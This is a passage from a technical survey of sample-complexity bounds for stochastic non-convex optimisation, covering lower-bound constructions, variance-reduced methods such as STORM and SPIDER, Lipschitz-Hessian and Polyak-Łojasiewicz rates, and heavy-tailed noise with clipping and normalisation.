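The constants omitted here are large. With them included, the chain has ΔL/(7,296ε) links, rounded down, which is zero in the example. The proof needs at least three links, so with ΔL = 1 it works only when ε is about 0.00005 or smaller. The final bound is ΔLσ²/ε² divided by about 62 million. The theorem establishes how the sample complexity depends on ε, Δ, L and σ, but it can't be used to estimate how many samples a particular problem will take.

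### From zero-respecting algorithms to all algorithms

The argument so far assumes that the algorithm moves only along coordinates in which some earlier stochastic gradient was non-zero. Arjevani and colleagues call such algorithms zero-respecting. SGD started at the origin is zero-respecting, with or without momentum. However, an algorithm designed around the construction could jump straight to a point where all coordinates are large and the gradient is tiny.

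A random rotation prevents this. The new function is f(x) = F(Uᵀx), where the columns of U are T perpendicular unit vectors drawn at random in a space of much higher dimension d. To move along an undiscovered direction, an algorithm now has to guess it. A guess of length R typically has a component of only about R/√d along any given direction. If d is large enough, these components all stay below the threshold of 1/4 for the whole run, and the algorithm gains almost nothing by guessing. The construction needs the threshold and the flat stretch in Ψ because a general algorithm's guesses will nearly always have small components along the undiscovered directions.

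The argument so far does not cover an algorithm that queries points so far from the origin that even a tiny fraction of their length is large. Arjevani and colleagues handle this case by first mapping the whole space smoothly into a ball. They also add a small multiple of ‖x‖² so that the gradient does not vanish far from the origin.

Against zero-respecting algorithms, the construction needs only one dimension per link, or 100 in the example. The rotation that extends it to all algorithms raises this to the order of T²/p dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, which is Δ²L²σ²/ε³, or a million in the example before constants. Exact function values are of little use in so many dimensions, because reconstructing a gradient from them by nudging each coordinate in turn takes d queries, and d is larger than the whole budget of T/p.

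### In convex problems the costs add

Arjevani and colleagues knew of no earlier setting in which the optimisation cost and the estimation cost multiply. For convex functions the two costs add, as Foster, Sekhari and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Complexity of Making the Gradient Small in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. Up to logarithms, the number of noisy gradients needed to reach an ε-stationary point of a convex function is

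√(ΔL/ε) + σ²/ε.

The first term is the number of exact gradients that an accelerated method needs, and the second is the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient. In the running example they add up to 10 + 100 = 110, compared with 10,000 for the chain.

The difference may arise because samples stay useful for longer in a convex problem. The tangent at any point of a convex function never lies above the function, so a gradient at one point restricts where the minimum can be. In the chain, a hundred samples taken on one link contain almost no information about the direction of the next, so the algorithm has to average out the noise again at each link.

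Plain SGD does not reach the convex rate. Its standard analysis gives a term of order ε⁻² for the gradient even when f is convex. To reach it, Foster and colleagues use Allen-Zhu's recursive regularisation, which first finds a rough minimiser x̂₁ and adds the penalty λ‖x − x̂₁‖² to f. It then roughly minimises the new function, adds a penalty twice as strong around the result, and repeats. The penalties make each problem more sharply curved and so easier to solve. They distort the gradient only slightly, because by then the method is already close to a minimiser. About log₂(L/λ) rounds are enough.

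Noise does not always raise the exponent for non-convex functions either. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) shows that the optimal rate is the same with and without noise when the gradient need not be continuous and the goal is a weaker notion of stationarity.

### A separate lower bound for SGD

*The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Drori and Shamir, 2019) proves a lower bound for SGD alone. The bound covers far fewer algorithms, but its constants are much better and its proof is simpler.

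The function f has a constant slope of √ε along the first axis. At each step, the noise pushes the iterate sideways by ησ along an axis that no earlier step has used. Along that axis, f is flat at the start, rises by Lη²σ²/16, and is flat again where the iterate lands, so the gradient is the same after the step as before it. The step also lowers f by ηε along the first axis, for a net decrease of ηε − Lη²σ²/16. This decrease is largest at η = 8ε/(Lσ²), where it equals 4ε²/(Lσ²). Since f can fall by Δ in total, SGD's squared gradient norm can stay at ε for about ΔLσ²/(4ε²) steps.

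These are the progress and noise from the upper-bound proof, here for a specific function. In the running example, the lower bound is about 2,500 steps. A sharper upper bound than the one derived earlier is 2ΔLσ²/ε², or 20,000 steps, which is only about eight times the lower bound. The lower bound also holds for step sizes that depend on the lengths and inner products of past iterates and gradients, as AdaGrad-Norm's do, and for methods that return a weighted average of the iterates.

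SGD can be just as slow even on convex quadratics with Gaussian noise. Suppose the step size η is constant and at most 1/L. Drori and Shamir show that the squared gradient stays above Δ/(25ηN) throughout a long run of N steps on a very flat quadratic, and that noise keeps it above Lησ²/4 on a quadratic with curvature L. Getting below ε on both therefore takes at least ΔLσ²/(100ε²) steps. They prove a bound of the same order for polynomially decaying step sizes. Both bounds apply even to the best iterate of the run, but not to averages of iterates. Plain SGD is a poor way to make the gradient small on convex problems, where recursive regularisation needs only about ε⁻¹ samples, but no method improves on the ε⁻² rate for general non-convex problems.

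Drori and Shamir also show why SGD's guarantee applies to a random iterate. If a method always returns its last iterate, or some fixed weighted average of its iterates, no dimension-independent bound can hold, however long the run. When gradients are exact, a counterexample needs only one variable. The function has a low plateau on the left, a high plateau on the right and a smooth slope between them. A run that starts far out on either plateau stays there. The output depends continuously on the starting point, so some starting point must lead to an output halfway up the slope, where the gradient is 1. Noise does not prevent this in high dimension, because noise with a fixed total variance can be negligible along one of very many axes.

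### How much depends on the dimension

The theorem of Arjevani and colleagues uses a different hard function for each accuracy ε, and the function's dimension grows as ε shrinks. On a fixed problem, SGD may therefore eventually converge faster than the worst case. As Drori and Shamir point out, the noise is also unusual because it depends in a carefully tailored way on the point where the gradient is estimated. The rare large gradient estimates grow like σ²/√ε as ε shrinks. Arjevani and colleagues leave open whether the bound still holds if every error is at most σ.

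Some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable, at least with exact gradients, because faster methods exist in low dimension. *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* (Chewi, Bubeck and Salim, 2022) fully resolves the one-dimensional case. Suppose that L = Δ = 1 and that f starts with slope −√ε. If f kept falling at that rate over a distance of 2/√ε, it would drop by 2, which is more than Δ allows, so it must level off or rise somewhere in that interval.

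A deterministic algorithm that uses only gradients can miss every place where f levels off or rises. Even if every query returns −√ε, some valid function still fits all the answers and rises between the queried points, until the algorithm has made about 1/ε queries. Random queries need fewer, because the places where f levels off or rises have a total length of at least order 1. About 1/√ε random points are enough to hit one, and bisection can then find a near-stationary point. An algorithm that also uses function values can bisect almost from the start and needs only about log(1/ε) queries.

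In two dimensions, the fast methods find a region that must contain an approximately stationary point, then shrink it. Suppose a region contains a point x such that f(y) > f(x) − √ε‖y − x‖ for every y on the boundary. Along a path of steepest descent from x, f falls by at least √ε per unit of length while the gradient norm is above √ε. The path therefore cannot leave the region, which must contain an approximately stationary point. With L = Δ = 1, the first region has a radius of about 1/√ε, and checking its boundary in d dimensions takes about ε^(−(d−1)/2) function values. In two dimensions this is ε^(−1/2), which Hollender and Zampetakis proved optimal.

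Chewi and colleagues conjectured that randomisation no longer helps in two dimensions when function values are unavailable. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) refuted this with an algorithm that needs about ε^(−2/3) gradients. The algorithm recovers differences in function value by integrating gradients sampled at random points along lines. It is not known whether this rate is optimal.

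The number of queries with exact answers is, up to constants and logarithms:

| Dimension | Gradients only, deterministic | Gradients only, randomised | Function values as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε⁻¹ | ε^(−1/2) | log(1/ε) |
| 2 | ε⁻¹ | between ε^(−1/2) and ε^(−2/3) | ε^(−1/2) |
| About ε⁻² or more | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻¹ |

In three or more dimensions, the boundary of the trap is so large that the method of Zhou and colleagues no longer beats gradient descent on an unbounded domain. Inside a box, other methods can beat gradient descent in higher dimensions too. Carmon and colleagues cite a grid search by Vavasis that needs about ε^(−d/(d+2)) queries, with an extra factor of 2^d, so its advantage shrinks quickly as d grows. Convex optimisation has cutting-plane methods, which need only about d·log(1/ε_opt) queries to reduce the optimality gap to ε_opt. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling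 in Fisher Information* (2026) notes that nobody has found an equivalent for stationary points. Chewi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may already be optimal once the dimension exceeds a multiple of log(1/ε), which would be far below the dimensions that the current proofs need.

Much less is known about noisy gradients in low dimension. In one dimension, ε⁻² is not a lower bound, because the random search succeeds with high probability within about ε^(−3/2) samples, up to logarithms. It needs about 1/√ε gradients, and averaging about σ²/ε samples estimates each of them accurately enough. In the running example, that is 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The lowest dimension in which ε⁻² samples are necessary appears to be an open question.

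The closest results concern the optimality gap on non-convex functions with extra structure. *New Lower Bounds for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization through Divergence Decomposition* (Saad, Lee and Orabona, 2025) studies classes of such functions, including L-smooth functions that satisfy ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖², where x* is the minimiser nearest to x. On this class, the best possible gap after N noisy gradients is of order Lσ²/(μ²N), up to logarithmic factors, once the dimension exceeds a multiple of log(L/μ). In one dimension, the paper's algorithm reduces the gap to about σ²/(μN), a factor of L/μ smaller. The sample complexity is of order 1/ε_opt in both cases, so on these functions a low dimension improves the constant but not the exponent.

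## Extra structure that lowers the number of samples

The hard function behind the ε⁻² lower bound is a chain of about ΔL/ε links, and an algorithm needs about σ²/ε noisy gradients to find each one. In the running example (Δ = L = σ² = 1, ε = 0.01), that is 100 links and 100 noisy gradients per link. An extra assumption can lower the sample complexity by shortening the chain or by reducing the number of noisy gradients needed to find each link.

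### Two gradients from one seed

The assumption that matters most in this literature is mean-squared smoothness:

E‖g(x, ξ) − g(y, ξ)‖² ≤ L̄²‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

The standard conditions only require the true gradient to change slowly. Here the noisy gradient must also change slowly, on average, when the seed ξ stays the same. By Jensen's inequality, f is then L̄-smooth, so we can take L ≤ L̄. In machine learning, reusing a seed usually means computing the gradient of one training example's loss at two parameter settings.

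Suppose an algorithm has a good estimate of the gradient at x and moves a short distance r to y. It can estimate the change in the gradient by subtracting a noisy gradient at x from one at y. The variance of this difference can be as large as 2σ² if the two gradients use separate seeds, however small r is, but it is at most L̄²r² if they share a seed. After a short step, updating the old estimate with a shared seed therefore takes far fewer samples than making a new one.

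Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, turned this into an algorithm called STORM, for stochastic recursive momentum:

d_t = g(x_t, ξ_t) + (1 − a)(d_{t−1} − g(x_{t−1}, ξ_t)),

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηd_t,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 gives plain SGD. Rearranging the first line shows how STORM differs from ordinary momentum:

d_t = [a g(x_t, ξ_t) + (1 − a)d_{t−1}] + (1 − a)[g(x_t, ξ_t) − g(x_{t−1}, ξ_t)].

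The first bracket is ordinary momentum with β = 1 − a, which lags the current gradient because its older gradients come from earlier points. If every step changes the gradient by v in the same direction, the lag builds up to about v/a. The second bracket corrects the old average for the move from x_{t−1} to x_t by adding an estimate of how much the gradient changed. That estimate is noisy, but its errors have mean zero and partly cancel over time, so they leave a squared error of order v²/a instead of the v²/a² that the lag would have left.

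### From the error recursion to ε^(−3/2)

Let e_t = d_t − ∇f(x_t) be the error in STORM's estimate. Subtracting ∇f(x_t) from the update gives

e_t = (1 − a)e_{t−1} + a n_t + (1 − a)c_t,

where n_t is the error of one noisy gradient and c_t is the error in the estimated change. Both average zero given the past, so their cross terms with e_{t−1} vanish in expectation. Since the last step had length η‖d_{t−1}‖,

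E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − a)E‖e_{t−1}‖² + 2a²σ² + 2L̄²η²E‖d_{t−1}‖².

The squared error, averaged over N steps, is at most the sum of three terms: 2aσ², 2L̄²η²/a times the average of E‖d_t‖², and a start-up term E‖e₁‖²/(aN).

The SGD proof needs an unbiased gradient, which STORM does not have, because x_t depends on errors that are still present in d_{t−1}. (Kumar and colleagues, who use STORM in a critic, describe its estimate as unbiased given the current point. That is true only on average over all runs.) A slightly different one-step inequality holds for any direction d_t, as long as η ≤ 1/(2L):

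f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + (η/2)‖e_t‖² − (η/4)‖d_t‖².

Now sum over the run and insert the bound on the error. With a = 4L̄²η² the terms in ‖d_t‖² cancel, and the average squared gradient norm is at most

2Δ/(ηN) + 8L̄²η²σ² + start-up term.

For SGD the noise term was Lησ². Here it shrinks like η², so the step size only has to shrink like √ε instead of ε. Taking η = √ε/(4L̄σ) makes the noise term ε/2, and

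N = 32ΔL̄σ/ε^(3/2)

steps bring the progress term down to ε/4. A first batch of σ³/(2ΔL̄√ε) samples does the same for the start-up term.

In the running example with L̄ = 1, the first batch has 5 samples, η is 0.025, and a is 0.0025, so STORM averages over about 400 gradients. It needs 32,000 steps with two gradients each, or 64,000 gradients in total, which is 20% fewer than the 80,000 for SGD. The difference is much larger at ε = 0.0001, where STORM needs 64 million gradients and SGD needs 800 million. The comparison also depends on L̄, which can be far larger than L. Ignoring constants, STORM needs fewer samples only if L̄/L is below σ/√ε.

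Cutkosky and Orabona avoid the first batch by shrinking the step size like t^(−1/3) and a like t^(−2/3), which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. They also give a version that sets its step sizes from the observed gradients and does not require σ, but its proof assumes bounded gradients. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, STORM reduced the training loss somewhat faster per iteration than Adam and AdaGrad, but its test accuracy was only slightly better than AdaGrad's. Comparing by iteration overstates STORM's speed, since each of its iterations computes two gradients.

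### SPIDER, the batch version

A year earlier, Fang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SPIDER*, had reached the same exponent with batches. Their method periodically restarts its gradient estimate from a large batch and updates it with smaller batches in between. With one of the parameter choices they allow, it works as follows:

- Every σ/√ε steps, average 2σ²/ε fresh gradients at the current point.
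- At every other step, draw 2σ/√ε seeds, compute the gradient at the current and the previous point for each, and add the average difference to the estimate.
- Move along the estimate by at most √ε/L̄.

The large batch leaves a squared error of at most ε/2. Because the steps are short, each update then adds at most ε/(2σ/√ε) = ε^(3/2)/(2σ), so σ/√ε updates add at most another ε/2. The squared error therefore stays below ε until the next restart. In the running example, SPIDER draws 200 samples at every tenth step and 20 at each of the others.

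Fang and colleagues compare the batch size that different methods need for a step that lowers f by about ε/L. SGD estimates the gradient anew at each step, which takes about σ²/ε samples. Earlier variance-reduced methods needed about σ/ε^(2/3), and SPIDER needs about σ/√ε. Every method takes about ΔL/ε steps, so the total number of samples grows like ε⁻² for SGD, ε^(−5/3) for the earlier variance-reduced methods and ε^(−3/2) for SPIDER. SPIDER's full bound is 16ΔL̄σ/ε^(3/2) + 2σ²/ε samples plus a smaller term, for an expected gradient norm of at most 5√ε.

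SPIDER also helps with a fixed dataset of n examples, where it can restart from the exact gradient. It then needs about n + ΔL̄√n/ε gradients, while gradient descent needs about nΔL/ε. Fang and colleagues proved that the √n factor is unavoidable when n is at most of order (ΔL̄/ε)².

### Why the assumption is indispensable

Arjevani and colleagues proved that SPIDER's rate is optimal. Under mean-squared smoothness, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

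ΔL̄σ/ε^(3/2) + σ²/ε

rounds of queries in the worst case, even if it may query many points with each seed. (Paczolay and colleagues start from this bound in their work on variance-reduced policy gradient.)

The proof uses the same chain as before, but the noise now changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. With probability p, a change in the hidden derivative appears 1/p times as large, so its mean square is 1/p times that of the true change. This makes L̄ about L/√p. For a fixed L̄, the function must therefore be much smoother, with L of order L̄√p, which is L̄√ε/σ. The chain then has about ΔL̄/(σ√ε) links. In the running example that is 10 links instead of 100, and each still takes 100 samples to find, for a total of 1,000.

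Without mean-squared smoothness, the ε⁻² lower bound applies even with shared seeds, because the difference between noisy gradients at two arbitrarily close points can be as noisy as a fresh estimate. Arjevani and colleagues left open whether mean-squared smoothness helps without shared seeds. A method that uses each seed only once might reach ε^(−3/2), or SGD's ε⁻² might be the best possible for such methods.

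One can also weaken the assumption gradually. Fradin, Sadiev and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, replace the mean square by the q-th moment:

E‖g(x, ξ) − g(y, ξ)‖^q ≤ L̄^q‖x − y‖^q, with q between 1 and 2.

For noise with finite variance, their bounds give an optimal sample complexity of order ε^(−(1+1/q)), which a normalised version of STORM attains for q above 1. The exponent rises continuously from 3/2 at q = 2 to 2 at q = 1, because in the chain a rare answer that is 1/p times too large raises the q-th moment by a factor of p^(1−q). At q = 1 this factor is 1, so the assumption no longer restricts the noise.

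### Lipschitz Hessians

In addition to the standard conditions, we assume that the Hessian of f, its matrix of second derivatives, changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. This assumption adds no condition on the noise in the gradients.

If the curvature can change at a rate of at most ρ, each link must be longer, so the chain has fewer links. The slope needs a distance of about ε^(1/4)/√ρ to rise to √ε and return to zero, which for small ε is longer than the earlier √ε/L. The function then falls by about ε^(3/4)/√ρ per link, so the chain has at most about Δ√ρ/ε^(3/4) links. With ρ = 1, the running example has about 32 links instead of 100 and needs about 3,160 samples, at 100 per link. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues proved the corresponding lower bound of order ε^(−7/4) for zero-respecting algorithms that use only stochastic gradients in *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic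 Optimization* (2020).

**Reaching ε^(−7/4).** Cutkosky and Mehta (2020), in *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD*, matched this rate without logarithmic factors or any dependence on the dimension. Their method moves a fixed distance η along the momentum average at each step. The new ingredient is a small change in where it evaluates the gradient:

y_t = x_t + ((1 − a)/a)(x_t − x_{t−1}).

The query point y_t lies ahead of x_t in the direction of the last step, so that x_t = (1 − a)x_{t−1} + a y_t. This makes x_t an average of the query points, with the same weights that the momentum gives their gradients. If the gradient were a linear function, the average of the gradients would equal the gradient at the average point, and there would be no lag. A Lipschitz Hessian makes the gradient nearly linear over short distances.

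A rough calculation gives the exponent. Averaging leaves a squared noise of about aσ², so a must be about ε/σ². Ordinary momentum lags behind the current gradient by about Lη/a, and keeping this lag below √ε requires η to be about ε^(3/2)/(Lσ²). Each step lowers f by about η√ε, so the method needs about ε⁻² samples, like SGD. With the shifted query points, the remaining error is about ρ(η/a)². The step length can then be as large as ε^(5/4)/(√ρσ²), and the sample complexity falls to Δ√ρσ²/ε^(7/4).

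**Hessian-vector products.** A Hessian-vector product is the Hessian multiplied by a chosen vector. It often takes about as much computation as a gradient, since it does not require the full matrix. If the algorithm also has access to noisy Hessian-vector products, with variance at most σ_H² for a unit vector, the rate improves to ε^(−3/2).

The method in the 2020 paper by Arjevani and colleagues resembles SPIDER but uses Hessian-vector products to estimate the change in the gradient. The change between two points equals the integral of the Hessian along the line between them, applied to the step. The method approximates this integral by sampling Hessian-vector products at evenly spaced points on the line, each with a new seed, so it needs neither shared seeds nor mean-squared smoothness. The Lipschitz condition limits the bias of this approximation, and the number of points grows with the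 square of the step length. The leading term of the sample complexity is Δσσ_H/ε^(3/2), which does not depend on L.

*Better SGD using Second-order Momentum* (2021) achieves the same exponent with a simpler method, which adds a Hessian-vector product to the momentum update to correct the lag.

Arjevani, Foster and their co-authors proved that noisy derivatives of still higher order do not improve the ε^(−3/2) rate. Their lower bound holds when an algorithm receives noisy derivatives of every order up to any fixed p, even if all of them are Lipschitz. With exact derivatives, each additional order improves the optimal rate, which is ε^(−(1+1/p)/2). This is ε⁻¹ for gradients, ε^(−3/4) for Hessians and close to ε^(−1/2) for large p. Arjevani and his co-authors also point out that second-order information brings little benefit once an algorithm can use shared seeds under mean-squared smoothness,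 because gradients alone already attain ε^(−3/2).

Second-order information does help to avoid saddle points. Suppose the goal is a point where the gradient is small and no direction curves downwards by more than γ. If the noise in the Hessian is bounded, their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−3/2) + ε⁻¹γ⁻² + γ⁻⁵ samples, up to logarithmic factors. For the common choice γ = ε^(1/4), the first two terms are equal and the third is smaller, so the rate remains ε^(−3/2) even with the curvature requirement.

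**Exact gradients.** Lipschitz Hessians also help without noise. Accelerated methods had already used them to improve on gradient descent's δ⁻² rate and reach δ^(−7/4). In November 2026, He and Jiang (2026), in *Gradient Descent Achieves O(ε^{-7/4}) Convergence*, showed that plain gradient descent reaches the same rate if one chooses its step sizes well. (The ε in their title is δ here.)

Their rule mixes short steps with some very long ones. One of its shorter schedules, in units of 1/L, is 1, 2, 1.17, 1, 6.83, 1. On a parabola with curvature L, the step of 6.83 alone would overshoot and increase the function, but the steps around it compensate. The step sizes in a schedule of about m steps add up to about m²/L, so on average each step achieves m times the usual decrease. The algorithm also shortens steps when the gradients are large, so that the Hessian cannot change much within one schedule.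 This limits m to about (L²/(ρδ))^(1/4), and dividing δ⁻² by m gives δ^(−7/4). He and Jiang developed the result with the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra Ultra and provide a version of the proof checked by the Lean proof assistant.

The theorem covers only exact gradients. In terms of the squared gradient norm, its bound is ε^(−7/8), so it is unrelated to the ε^(−7/4) bound for noisy gradients despite the resemblance. The method does not extend to noisy gradients in any obvious way, because its long steps can amplify an earlier gradient error by a factor of order m².

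### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The assumptions so far make a stationary point cheaper to find. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which is the squared version of gradient domination, also guarantees that it is a good solution, even if f is not convex:

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − inf f) for all x, with some μ > 0.

Substitution alone gives SGD a rate of ε_opt⁻², but using the inequality at every step gives a much better one. Let h_k be the expected optimality gap at step k. The one-step inequality for SGD becomes

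h_{k+1} ≤ (1 − μη_k)h_k + Lη_k²σ²/2.

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the gap and adds a little noise. With the decreasing step size η_k = 2/(μk + 2L), induction on k gives

h_N ≤ max(2Lσ²/μ², 2LΔ/μ)/(N + 2L/μ),

so the sample complexity is of order 1/ε_opt. The bound also applies to the last iterate, so there is no need to pick one at random. With μ = 0.1, ε_opt = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, SGD needs about 20,000 samples, whereas the substitution would have given 2 million. Because f is L-smooth, the squared gradient norm is at most 2L times the gap, and the number of samples for an ε-stationary point grows like 1/ε as well.

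The PL inequality limits the length of the chain. Where the gradient norm is √ε, the function is at most ε/(2μ) above its infimum. Each link lowers the function by about ε/L, so at most about L/μ links remain, however small ε is. Only the number of samples per link, σ²/ε, still depends on ε.

No method can improve the exponent. The functions in the lower bound by Saad, Lee and Orabona, from the end of the previous section, also satisfy a PL inequality (with their μ²/L in place of μ). The best possible gap on these functions after N samples is of order 1/N. Reinforcement-learning objectives generally satisfy only a weaker form of gradient domination, with the gradient norm in place of its square, so this rate does not carry over to them directly.

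### Noise that vanishes at the solution

In the hard construction, the noise has variance σ² while the squared gradient is only about ε. This cannot happen if the noise shrinks along with the gradient:

E‖g(x, ξ) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ κ‖∇f(x)‖² for some constant κ.

A typical case is a model with enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. At such a solution the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so the oracle returns zero whichever example it draws. The condition is stronger than this because it requires the noise to vanish at every stationary point, including saddles.

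Under this condition, SGD can use the same step size for every ε. Replacing σ² by κ‖∇f(x)‖² in the one-step inequality and choosing η = 1/((1 + κ)L) gives an expected decrease of at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2(1 + κ)L) per step. SGD therefore needs at most 2(1 + κ)ΔL/ε samples, which is 1 + κ times the bound for exact gradients. For the running example with κ = 1, that bound is 400 samples. If the PL inequality also holds, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per step, and (1 + κ)(L/μ)log(Δ/ε_opt) samples are enough.

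The dependence on κ is also the best possible, at least for zero-respecting algorithms. The noisy oracle from the chain satisfies the condition if it reveals the next coordinate with probability p = 1/(1 + κ). Each of the roughly ΔL/ε links then takes 1 + κ queries on average.

In practice a model may fit its data only approximately, which leaves some variance σ₀² even where the gradient is zero. This variance brings back a term of order ΔLσ₀²/ε², which stays below the ΔL/ε term until ε falls to about σ₀²/(1 + κ). SGD can therefore converge at the faster rate for a long time before the residual noise slows it down.

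The table lists the rates under different assumptions. The last column gives only the power of ε (or ε_opt), evaluated at 0.01. It omits the constants, which can change the ranking for a given problem.

| Assumption added to the standard conditions | Sample complexity | Matching lower bound | Power at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε⁻² | Yes | 10,000 |
| Lipschitz Hessian, stochastic gradients only | ε^(−7/4) | Yes, for zero-respecting algorithms | 3,160 |
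| Mean-squared smoothness, two gradients per seed | ε^(−3/2) | Yes | 1,000 |
| Same with the q-th moment, 1 < q < 2 | ε^(−(1+1/q)) | Yes | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Lipschitz Hessian, noisy Hessian-vector products | ε^(−3/2) | Yes, for zero-respecting algorithms | 1,000 |
| PL inequality | ε_opt⁻¹ | Yes | 100 |
| Noise variance at most κ‖∇f‖² | ε⁻¹ | Yes, for zero-respecting algorithms | 100 |
| Lipschitz Hessian, exact gradients | ε^(−7/8) | ε^(−6/7) for deterministic algorithms, as of 2020 | 56 |

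## Heavier noise and rougher functions

Almost every rate so far assumes that the noise has finite variance and that the gradient changes at a limited speed. Both assumptions can fail in practice. *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (Hübler, Fatkhullin and He, 2024) cites studies of image classification, language-model training and reinforcement learning that found heavy-tailed gradient noise, in which huge errors are so common that the variance appears to be infinite. Even a finite variance can be so large that a bound containing σ² is of little use.

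A weaker assumption limits a lower moment of the error:

E‖g(x, ξ) − ∇f(x)‖^p ≤ σ^p, for some p between 1 and 2.

When p = 2, a bound on the p-th moment of the gradient error is the usual variance bound. If the probability of an error larger than t falls like t^(−1.6), the variance is infinite, but the p-th moment is still bounded for p = 1.5.

### The two factors in the heavy-tailed rate

For L-smooth functions and small δ, the optimal number of noisy gradients is of order

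(ΔL/δ²) · (σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)),

which grows like δ^(−2−p/(p−1)). The first factor is the number of steps that gradient descent needs with exact gradients. The second is the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient to within δ.

The second factor grows because averaging is less effective on heavy-tailed noise. By an inequality of von Bahr and Esseen, the p-th moment of a sum of b independent errors with mean zero is at most about 2bσ^p. The average of b errors therefore has typical size σ/b^((p−1)/p), up to a constant. This average shrinks like b^(−1/2) when p = 2, but only like b^(−1/3) when p = 1.5. Setting its typical size equal to δ gives b = (σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)).

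At p = 2, each estimate takes (σ/δ)² samples and the total is of order δ⁻⁴, or ε⁻², as before. At p = 1.5, each estimate takes (σ/δ)³ samples and the total is of order δ⁻⁵, or ε^(−5/2). In the running example (δ = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1), the total rises from 10,000 samples to 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The upper bounds here limit the expected gradient norm but not the expected square of that norm, so the ε^(−5/2) rate is for reaching an expected norm of about √ε.

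Liu and Zhou (2024), in *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, proved the matching lower bound for zero-respecting algorithms. Their proof uses the chain of coordinates from the finite-variance proof, where the oracle reveals the next coordinate with probability θ and scales it up by 1/θ. The p-th moment of the output is then about δ^p θ^(1−p), so θ can be as small as (δ/σ)^(p/(p−1)). For p = 1.5 in the running example, the oracle returns 100 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.1 and the 1.5-th moment is 1, as required, but the variance is about 10.

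### Clipping and normalising the step

The proof for SGD does not work here because it uses the expected squared error. On the parabola f(x) = Lx²/2, a single step with infinite-variance noise makes the expected squared gradient infinite. Liu and Zhou therefore write that SGD fails under such noise, but its expected gradient norm can still converge. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) cite a bound for constant step sizes that grows like δ^(−2p/(p−1)). At p = 1.5 this is δ⁻⁶, while the optimum is δ⁻⁵.

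**Clipping** shortens any noisy gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ and keeps its direction. This makes the variance finite but introduces a bias, because the rare large gradients contribute to the mean. Suppose p = 1.5 and the 1.5-th moment of the noisy gradient itself is at most 1. The second moment after clipping is then at most √λ, and the bias is at most 1/√λ. With λ = 100, these bounds are 10 and 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 then takes an average of at most 1,000 clipped gradients, the same number of samples per estimate as in the optimal rate.

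Hübler and colleagues point out that the proofs let the clipping threshold grow during the run, typically like t^(1/(3p−2)) at step t, so that the bias fades. Practitioners usually set a small constant instead, such as 0.25. In the language-modelling experiments of Hübler and colleagues, such constant thresholds clipped more and more gradients until every gradient was clipped. Clipped SGD is then the same as normalised SGD, because every step has the same length.

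**Normalisation** makes every step the same length from the start:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηg_k/‖g_k‖.

Let e_k be the error in g_k. Because g_k points along its own direction, the inner product of ∇f(x_k) with g_k/‖g_k‖ is at least ‖∇f(x_k)‖ − 2‖e_k‖, and smoothness gives

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − η‖∇f(x_k)‖ + 2η‖e_k‖ + Lη²/2.

The error now appears to the first power, so the bound does not depend on its variance. Summing over N steps bounds the average gradient norm by Δ/(ηN) + Lη/2 plus twice the average error. A step length of order δ/L and about ΔL/δ² steps reduce the first two terms to order δ, and a batch of about (σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)) samples at each step does the same for the third. Hübler and colleagues proved that this method matches the lower bound in its dependence on Δ, L and σ as well as on δ.

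Without a batch, normalising single noisy gradients can point most steps the wrong way. Momentum can replace the batch. Liu and Zhou use one sample per step and average over roughly the last (σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)) gradients. The steps must be shorter by the same factor to keep the average from lagging behind the current gradient, so the total number of samples is unchanged.

These settings depend on p, which a user rarely knows. Liu and Zhou showed that a step length of order N^(−3/4) and a momentum parameter of 1 − N^(−1/2) work for any p, but the sample complexity rises to δ^(−2p/(p−1)). Hübler and colleagues obtained the same rate and proved that normalised SGD cannot improve on it when its step length and batch size are fixed powers of N.

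Sun, Liu and Yuan (2024) report in *Gradient Normalization Provably Benefits Nonconvex SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that combining clipping and normalisation gives better rates than either alone, especially as the noise diminishes. Hübler and colleagues object that the paper's noise assumption implicitly bounds the noise. In their language-modelling experiments, clipped SGD did not outperform normalised SGD, despite having two parameters to tune instead of one.

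### A machine-checked guarantee for Adam

Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, rescales the step in each coordinate separately. It keeps a running average m of the coordinate's noisy derivatives, with memory parameter β₁, and a running average v of their squares, with memory parameter β₂. The coordinate then moves by −ηm/(√v + τ), where τ is a small damping constant.

Tyurin and colleagues proved that Adam can attain the optimal exponent δ^(−2−p/(p−1)) under heavy-tailed noise. The result comes from LongTails, a system in which AI agents search for better sample-complexity bounds and the proof assistant Lean 4 checks every proof. A researcher fixes the problem class, the oracle and the accuracy goal. Lean then verifies that a single algorithm reaches the goal within the stated number of oracle calls on every problem in the class. The algorithm receives only the permitted parameters,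 so it cannot be tailored to a hidden function.

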